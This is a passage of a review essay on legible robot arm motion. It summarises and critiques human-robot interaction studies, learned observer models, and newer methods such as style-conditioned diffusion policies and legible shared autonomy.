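Zhao and colleagues also found that direction, including where the hand points, affects how quickly people identify the goal. Each participant watched 150 eight-second reaches along five kinds of path. On average, they settled on the right cup soonest when the hand moved in a straight line and pointed at the cup throughout. They took significantly longer when the hand followed the same kind of line but pointed down at the table.

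An exaggerated, curved path with the hand pointing at the cup came second. It did not differ significantly from the straight path, so the experiment showed no measurable benefit or harm from exaggeration. Zhao and colleagues suggest that exaggeration did not help because the row was crowded. A hand that curves away from one cup heads toward another, as with the middle one of three bottles. They designed the curve themselves instead of using Dragan's formula, which might well have produced a straighter path for the cups in the middle.

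The path that was shortest in the robot's joint angles was the least clear early in the reach. This supports Dragan and Srinivasa's caution about using joint angles as the expected cost.

In *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion* (2016), Bodden, Rakita and colleagues compared several planning methods in a series of experiments. The best method depended partly on the arm's design and on the measure of success. According to Kebüde and colleagues, these experiments also showed that simple, straight movements can be as expressive as legible ones, depending on how humanlike the robot is.

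Testing with only a few objects can also miss a difference between planners that appears in a crowded scene. Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues compared their planner with one based on earlier work by Bodden's group by having 40 people watch real robots use them. With five objects in a row, the planners did about equally well. With 20 objects scattered over the table, people's guesses were worse for both planners, but significantly better for the one by Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues.

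### Making tea with a robot

People in these experiments only had to guess, so the results don't show whether an earlier guess is useful. For *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people work with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the person gathered the tea ingredients that went with that colour. People could start sooner if they knew earlier which cup the robot was fetching.

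Each person filled four orders with the robot using predictable motion, four with it using legible motion based on Dragan and Srinivasa's formula, and four with it using functional motion, which only has to reach the cup without hitting anything. The functional motion came from a standard planner that searches partly at random, so the robot's path could be roundabout.

All three motions took the same time. Dragan and colleagues generated several functional paths and used the one with the lowest legibility score, so the experiment shows the effect of functional motion at its worst rather than its usual effect.

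The main test was the third order, when the robot had to choose between two cups that were close together. Coordination time was measured from the robot's first movement until the person named the right cup or reached for the right ingredients. It was 33% shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = 0.01), and 17 of the 18 people were faster with legible motion. Coordination took by far the longest with functional motion. On the first order, when the cups were far apart, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion, as the theory predicts.

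People lost some of this gain while they gathered the ingredients. Some who had identified the cup early looked back at the robot to make sure. Total time did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion (p = 0.27).

That test may have missed a real gain. Fifteen of the 18 people finished sooner with legible motion, and a split that uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The degrees of freedom in the paper suggest that the analysis treated the 54 trials as coming from 54 different people, which can hide a small but consistent difference. Legible motion probably saved time overall, though less than the coordination times suggest.

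When people had to choose between the three kinds of motion, 12 of the 18 preferred the legible one. But they did not rate legible motion significantly higher than predictable motion on fluency, trust, safety or the robot's capability. Both scored higher than functional motion on every scale. Some people thought the functional robot was searching for a cup, and one said it had "tricked me".

The questionnaire also asked how predictable each motion was. People tended to rate the legible motion higher on this too, and their predictability and legibility ratings correlated at 0.91. Some described the legible path as "direct" or "efficient", and some mistakenly thought the predictable one had started toward the wrong cup. Dragan and colleagues think people convinced themselves afterwards that they would have expected whichever motion made the job easier. By contrast, people who only watched videos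 chose the predictable path as the more expected one. Ratings given after working with a robot can therefore reflect how well the work went as much as how the robot moved.

### When people don't hurry

A second experiment in joint work had almost the opposite result. In *Effects of Integrated Intent Recognition and Communication on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chang, Gutierrez and colleagues (2018) asked 18 students to empty cups with a robot. The robot chose one of two bins, and the student had to pour into the same one. With legible motion, students rated the teamwork as more fluent and the robot as more capable, but their tendency to start moving toward the correct bin sooner was only marginally significant (p < 0.09).

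Many students seemed to be trying to pour at the same moment as the robot rather than to finish quickly. Response times can't distinguish someone who knows the bin early but waits for the robot from someone who is still unsure. In the tea experiment, people said which cup they expected, so the measure depended less on when they chose to act. With 18 people in each experiment, some of the disagreement could also be due to chance.

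Behaviour was also hard to interpret in the hallway experiments, since the robot could end a conflict earlier just by moving out of the way. Behaviour during joint work shows whether a robot's motion is useful, but not always whether people understood it.

### Correcting a robot's mistakes

Legible motion could also help people notice a robot's mistake in time to prevent it. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* tested this with 60 people who supervised a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. They could take hold of the arm and guide it whenever they thought it was going wrong. They believed the robot was learning from them, but its movements were planned in advance.

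The robot was set to succeed without help in either 25% or 75% of trials, and it moved in a predictable, legible or deliberately misleading way. Each of the six combinations had ten participants, who each supervised 64 trials.

| | Robot set to succeed in 25% of trials | Robot set to succeed in 75% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary corrections that people missed | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successful movements that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
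| Path remaining at the correction, predictable motion | 4.6% | 14.2% |
| Path remaining at the correction, legible motion | 4.4% | 16.1% |

Legible motion did not significantly improve people's judgement of when to step in, and there was no evidence that it led them to step in earlier. The robot's competence had a much larger effect, but it was the opposite of what was predicted. People were quick to correct the competent robot, even when it would have succeeded, and waited longer before correcting the incompetent one. The study suggests that they had higher expectations of the competent robot and gave the incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

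The last two rows of the table may explain why legibility made so little difference. Even with the competent robot, people let the arm complete about 85% of its path before taking hold of it. By then, a predictable movement has also made its goal fairly clear, so signalling the goal earlier helps little.

The candidate goals may also have been a problem. Half of the planned failures missed the holes altogether, so a person who saw the arm swing wide might have taken it for the start of a miss. The study did not test this explanation. It also had only ten people in each combination, so it could have failed to detect a modest benefit.

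One of the study's measures also relied on an observer model. The study used the model to calculate which goals the robot's motion suggested up to the moment people stepped in, then compared those goals with the correct one to estimate how far the robot seemed to have strayed. If the model is wrong, the estimate is wrong too, even though real people decided when to step in. The elapsed time and the remaining path, which don't depend on the model, showed the same effect of competence.

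Legible motion may have made the corrections harder to interpret. Robots that learn from corrections often assume that people put in more effort to be more precise. People who used more force tended to place the shape more precisely, but for the incompetent robot this link was significantly weaker with legible than with predictable motion. A robot that treats a hard push as a precise instruction could therefore learn the wrong thing. The analysis treated all of a person's trials as independent, which may make this difference look more certain than it is.

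### From online videos to a museum

Many experiments on legible motion used videos. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) tested the same robot signals on 97 people online and 139 visitors to a science museum in Munich. On average, people interpreted 65% of the signals correctly online and 35% in the museum.

The signals came either from lights on a wheeled robot or from a small humanoid mounted on top of it, which spoke, gestured and turned its head. To announce a turn, for example, the robot stopped and either swept a yellow light along its base or had the humanoid point and say "Turning left". The robot did not use the shape of its path as a signal, so the drop can't be applied directly to legible motion.

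Accuracy fell most for the lights. Schreiter and colleagues suggest that noise, distractions and different viewing angles made the signals harder to interpret in the museum. Online viewers could replay the videos, while museum visitors watched the robot live in groups of 5 to 30. Online and museum participants were also recruited differently, so the setting may not account for the whole drop.

The size of the difference between the settings is also uncertain. With both settings combined, people recognised four of the humanoid's five messages 85%, 91%, 77% and 54% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with its reported overall average of 55%. If the overall scores counted unanswered questions as wrong, missing answers could explain part of the difference.

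The share of correct answers fell by almost half between the online study and the museum, but people's ratings of how easy the signals were to understand fell only from 3.33 to 2.95. A designer who had collected only ratings would have seen just a slight decline.

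## Learning the observer model from people, and teaching people the robot's habits

Researchers usually collect people's guesses about a robot's goal to test a planner that is already finished. The guesses also show how people infer a goal from a movement, so a robot could use them to reduce the error in its observer model. People could also reduce this error by learning what to expect from the robot, while its model and way of moving stay the same.

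### A network that learns from guesses

In *SLOT-V*, Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) replaced the hand-written formula with a neural network. They trained it on legible and illegible robot movements, along with the share of viewers who thought the robot was heading for each candidate goal.

For each position Q of the hand and each goal G, the network calculates a value V. It receives only the position of Q relative to G, and V is high if a hand in that position suggests that goal. The model adds up the values along the path and turns the totals into probabilities:

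Score(path, G) = ∫ V(Q − G) dt

P(G | path) = exp(Score(path, G)) / Σ exp(Score(path, G′))

The sum runs over all the candidate goals G′. Training adjusts the network so that these probabilities match the viewers' choices more closely. To plan a movement, the robot keeps the network fixed and adjusts the path by gradient ascent, as before.

Suppose V starts as minus the distance to the goal, and 100 people watch the swing on the two-bottle grid until the hand reaches (1.5, 2). If the model averages V over just the start and that point, it gives the right-hand bottle a probability of 0.64. If only 40 viewers choose that bottle, because the others expect a large arm to swing right before it reaches left, training changes V to bring the prediction closer to 0.40. After enough such examples, the planner would stop swinging right to signal the right-hand bottle, whereas a robot with a fixed expected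 cost would keep doing so.

Wallkötter and colleagues simulated 100,000 random reaches toward cubes on a table and labelled them with four existing legibility scores, to see whether the network could learn to reproduce each score. The training scenes had two, three, five or six cubes, and some of the test scenes had four or eight. They have not yet trained the network on people's guesses.

| Score that supplied the labels | Accuracy on new reaches in familiar scenes | With cubes in new positions | With new numbers of cubes |
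|---|---|---|---|
| Dragan's score | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Nikolaidis and colleagues' viewpoint score | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| EffDist | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FastApp | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

An IRL method trained on the same reaches did worse in every test, with accuracies between 0.75 and 0.88. The network worked well in new scenes, probably because it processes one goal at a time and measures positions from that goal. But the hand-written scores were treated as the correct answers, so the network could at best reproduce them, including their mistakes about people.

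Human labels would also take a lot of work to collect. The network needed about 10,000 different reaches to get to 80% accuracy, which Wallkötter and colleagues consider too many for people to label by hand. With about 80 viewers per reach, as in the first test of their comparison of ten legibility scores, 10,000 reaches would take about 800,000 viewings. Training on the same examples several times could reduce the number of reaches needed, but people's guesses are also noisier than a formula's output.

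A network trained on the share of viewers who chose each goal learns about an average observer. If 60 people are certain that the hand is going right and 40 are certain that it is going left, the label is the same as for 100 people who are each 60% sure that it is going right. The difference matters when a robot faces one person. A separate network could learn from that person's guesses alone, but it would need thousands of them.

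More labels would not correct every error either. The network adds up values for single positions, so it gives a path and its reverse the same probabilities. People in the restaurant experiment said they relied mainly on the robot's direction of movement, which the network cannot represent. Adding the hand's velocity to the input might help.

Wallkötter and colleagues tested the network's predictions on random paths but did not use the network to plan paths. Planning is a harder test because a planner searches for the path with the highest score, so it tends to find paths that the network scores too highly. A learned model may therefore still need a limit such as the trust region.

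### Learning from how people react

A robot can also learn legible motion without predicting anyone's beliefs. In *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions* (Busch, Grizou and colleagues, 2017), a humanoid robot reached for one of several coloured buttons, and a person had to press a button of the same colour as soon as they felt confident which one the robot would push. The robot tried different movements and received a reward when the pair finished quickly and without mistakes.

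The reward does not measure legibility, but someone who recognises the robot's button early can press their own early. If a swing to the right confused the person, the pair would finish later or make a mistake, and the robot would learn to avoid that swing without needing to know what the person had expected. In two experiments, Stulp, Grizou and colleagues (2015) had already found that people predicted the robot's intentions earlier as it adapted in this way (*Facilitating Intention Prediction for Humans by Optimizing Robot Motions*).

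Thirty people took part in the 2017 experiments. The robot learned from one person at a time, but movements optimised for one person were also more legible to others. How well the movements transferred to other people depended on how the robot represented them. Each person may have got used to the robot during training, but that would not explain why its movements were also clearer to others.

This method needs far fewer people than labelling thousands of reaches would, but they have to work with the robot while it learns. The robot also learns little from each attempt, since a slow press could mean the person was confused or being careful. Because the robot learns movements rather than a model of the observer, it may have to train again if the buttons are moved.

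Bied and Chetouani (2020), in *Integrating an Observer in Interactive Reinforcement Learning to Learn Legible Trajectories*, also gave a learning agent feedback from an observer, but their observer was a program. They tried three versions, each with a different way of estimating the probability that the agent was heading for its goal. According to Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Improvement and Evaluation of the Policy Legibility in Reinforcement Learning*, the rewards were based on the distance to the goal, the path's cost compared with that of the best path, or Dragan's legibility function. In five simulated environments, the agent's paths scored significantly higher for legibility than those of an agent trained without the feedback. The agent can practise as much as needed because no person has to give feedback, but the method still uses an explicit observer model and learns nothing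 about real people.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues also used a program as the observer. Their agent gets an extra reward when an action reduces the observer's uncertainty about the agent's goal, measured by entropy, which is highest when all goals seem equally likely. In a maze with six exits, the modeled observer recognised the agent's exit at step 8 instead of step 11. However, the agent gets the same extra reward for making the observer confident of the wrong exit as for making it equally confident of the right one, although the agent loses some of that reward if the observer later becomes unsure again.

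### Teaching people how HERB moves

People find it hard to demonstrate the arm movements they expect, and learning from such demonstrations is difficult for a robot with many joints. In *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014), Dragan and Srinivasa instead kept HERB's way of moving fixed and let people learn it from examples.

Twenty-five people watched videos of HERB reaching for a bottle in 13 different places on a table, ordered from the simplest reach to the most complex. The instructions told them to try to learn how the robot moves. Before and after the videos, they took the same test with six situations. In each one, they saw where the bottle was, described the reach they expected, and then watched three reaches, one of which was HERB's own. They chose the reach that matched their expectation, if any did. Because people always knew the goal, the test measured predictability.

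Familiarisation raised the share of correct choices from 62% to 77%. People were right only 84% of the time even in situations they had seen among the examples, and they did not improve when the bottle was in one of two new places. They were still fairly confident that they could predict HERB's movements, with an average rating of 5.8 out of 7.

Dragan and Srinivasa then repeated the experiment with less natural motion. They changed the cost function so that HERB avoided moving its wrist and moved its shoulder more, the opposite of what people do when they reach. After training, accuracy among 24 new participants rose from 34%, about chance, to only 48%. In the test situations that included HERB's more natural reach as an alternative, 48% of people chose it after training, while 43% chose the kind of reach they had just been watching.

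People did no better with 21 examples than with 13, and they did worse with 29, especially in situations they had already seen. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that people given many examples may look for a general rule and remember the individual cases less well, but they caution that the drop could be due to chance.

Their results do not show why learning stalled. If people had merely started with a strong expectation of natural motion, further examples should have kept weakening it. Perhaps most of them never considered that HERB might treat its wrist and shoulder differently. In that case, they would have had trouble finding the right rule from videos that showed HERB's motion without explaining it, however many reaches they saw.

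Better predictions also had a practical drawback. Sixteen people stood beside the real robot, as close as they thought they could without being hit during a reach. After familiarisation, they stood 19 centimetres closer on average. Their average distance was then almost exactly the safe distance, but half of them stood too close, including five of the eight who had seen the more natural motion. The increase in the number standing too close was only marginally significant. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer because it keeps people from trusting the robot too much.

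Familiarisation also makes the observer model harder to choose. After a few examples, some people will expect the robot's usual reach while others will keep their original expectations, and the same swing can mean different things to the two groups. Dragan and Srinivasa did not test whether people who had learned HERB's habits were better at inferring an unknown goal. *Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023) follows up their work and also has people learn to predict a robot's movements from videos.

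### A generator that checks for ambiguity

More recent systems learn to generate legible motion from examples, without necessarily learning how people interpret it. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, from March 2026, uses a diffusion model, a neural network that starts with random noise and turns it into a movement step by step. The network learned from 200 simulated movements for each of two tasks, reaching for a block and driving to a goal. A program drew these movements as curves, some nearly straight and others strongly bent.

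One small add-on network then learned a legible style from the most legible fifth of these movements, and another learned an efficient style from the most efficient fifth. To choose between them, the robot computes an ellipse that covers much of the way to its goal. If the other object lies inside the ellipse, the scene counts as ambiguous and the robot uses the legible style. Otherwise, it uses the efficient style.

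Neither step uses data from observers. The paper defines ambiguity in terms of an observer's posterior, but the robot uses the ellipse as a quick substitute. The evaluation measures legibility by the hand's distance from the wrong object, with more weight on the early part of the movement. This is reasonable when two objects are close together, but it ignores the distance to the intended object. On the two-bottle grid, a hand that backed away from the table to (0, −3) would be 7.1 units from the left bottle, farther than on any of the swings. It would also be 7.1 units from the right bottle, so its position would favour neither.

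The robot is unlikely to make such a movement, because it stays close to the curves in its training data. This limits exaggeration much as the trust region does, except that the limit depends on which curves the program drew.

In ambiguous reaching scenes, the add-ons raised the diffusion model's normalised distance score from 0.52 to 0.70 but lowered its efficiency from 0.67 to 0.43. In clear scenes, efficiency rose from 0.65 to 0.80. An earlier diffusion model, Legibility Diffuser, exaggerated more in ambiguous scenes but also took inefficient paths when there was no need to. The computed scores therefore suggest that the switch between styles works as intended. A real arm also carried out the reaches, but nobody tested whether people found them clearer, and the paper leaves user studies to future work.

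### Showing people what the robot thinks they want

In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot infers the person's goal and helps them reach it. The person knows the goal but can't see whether the robot has understood it. *Legible Shared Autonomy*, from June 2026, therefore uses legible motion to show which goal the robot has inferred.

The robot scores each possible step by comparing how likely it would be for two goals:

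L(step) = log P(step | inferred goal) − log P(step | most likely rival)

The probabilities come from a model of how the user moves the joystick. A step is more likely the more progress it makes toward the goal and the less effort it takes. The robot already uses this model to infer the user's goal, and also uses it to predict how the user will interpret the arm's movement. It thus assumes the user asks what they would be trying to reach if they had moved the arm that way. Csibra and Gergely describe this as one of the ways people attribute goals, but the model was not learned from people watching the arm.

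With two goals, the effort is the same for both and cancels out. Apart from a constant, the score then depends only on how much nearer the step brings the hand to one goal than to the other. On the two-bottle grid, a one-centimetre step straight toward the right bottle also brings the hand 0.88 centimetres nearer to the left one, a difference of 0.12. A step turned 30 degrees further to the right brings the hand 0.87 centimetres nearer to the right bottle and 0.53 nearer to the left, a difference of 0.34. The turned step is nearly three times as informative but makes 13% less progress toward the right bottle.

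The robot balances this score against progress toward the goal. It also takes more control when it is confident and close to the goal, reducing the user's share from 60% to as little as 20%. If the user lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely.

In a simulation study, 20 people steered a dot toward one of two objects that lay in almost the same direction. The program paused halfway and asked which object the robot had inferred. They answered correctly in 54% of trials with ordinary assistance, 96% with a moderate weight on legibility and 99% with a high one. They found assistance with the high weight the most intuitive but did not rate it higher for collaboration, and some said the robot was too assertive.

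People were also asked whether the robot had understood their intention. They said yes in 38% of trials with ordinary assistance and in at least 96% with either legible version. The paper treats this as a measure of how well people perceived the robot's understanding, but "no" was the correct answer whenever the robot had inferred the wrong object. Some of the increase could therefore have come from the robot understanding people better, since they could correct a visible mistake sooner.

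Fifteen people then used a real arm to reach for one of two boxes eight centimetres apart. With legible assistance, they used 27% less joystick input and rated the robot 8.3 out of 10 for intuitiveness instead of 5.1, but the task took 12% longer. Partly for safety, the researchers did not stop the arm to ask participants which box it had inferred, so the evidence that people understood it better comes from their ratings and joystick use.

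Neither study tested what happens when the robot is confident but wrong. Legible motion would make the mistake easier to see, but the user might have only a fifth of the control when trying to correct it. The studies also used just two objects.

The joystick gives this robot a continuous response from the observer, which a robot reaching for a bottle usually lacks. A hallway robot can use a pedestrian's movements similarly. But the joystick-controlled robot treats the user's input only as evidence about their goal. Suppose it has correctly inferred that the user wants the right-hand bottle and swings right to show this, but the user thinks it is going past the bottle and pushes the joystick left. The robot then raises the probability that the user wants the left-hand bottle, when the mistake is in its model of how the user interprets the swing.
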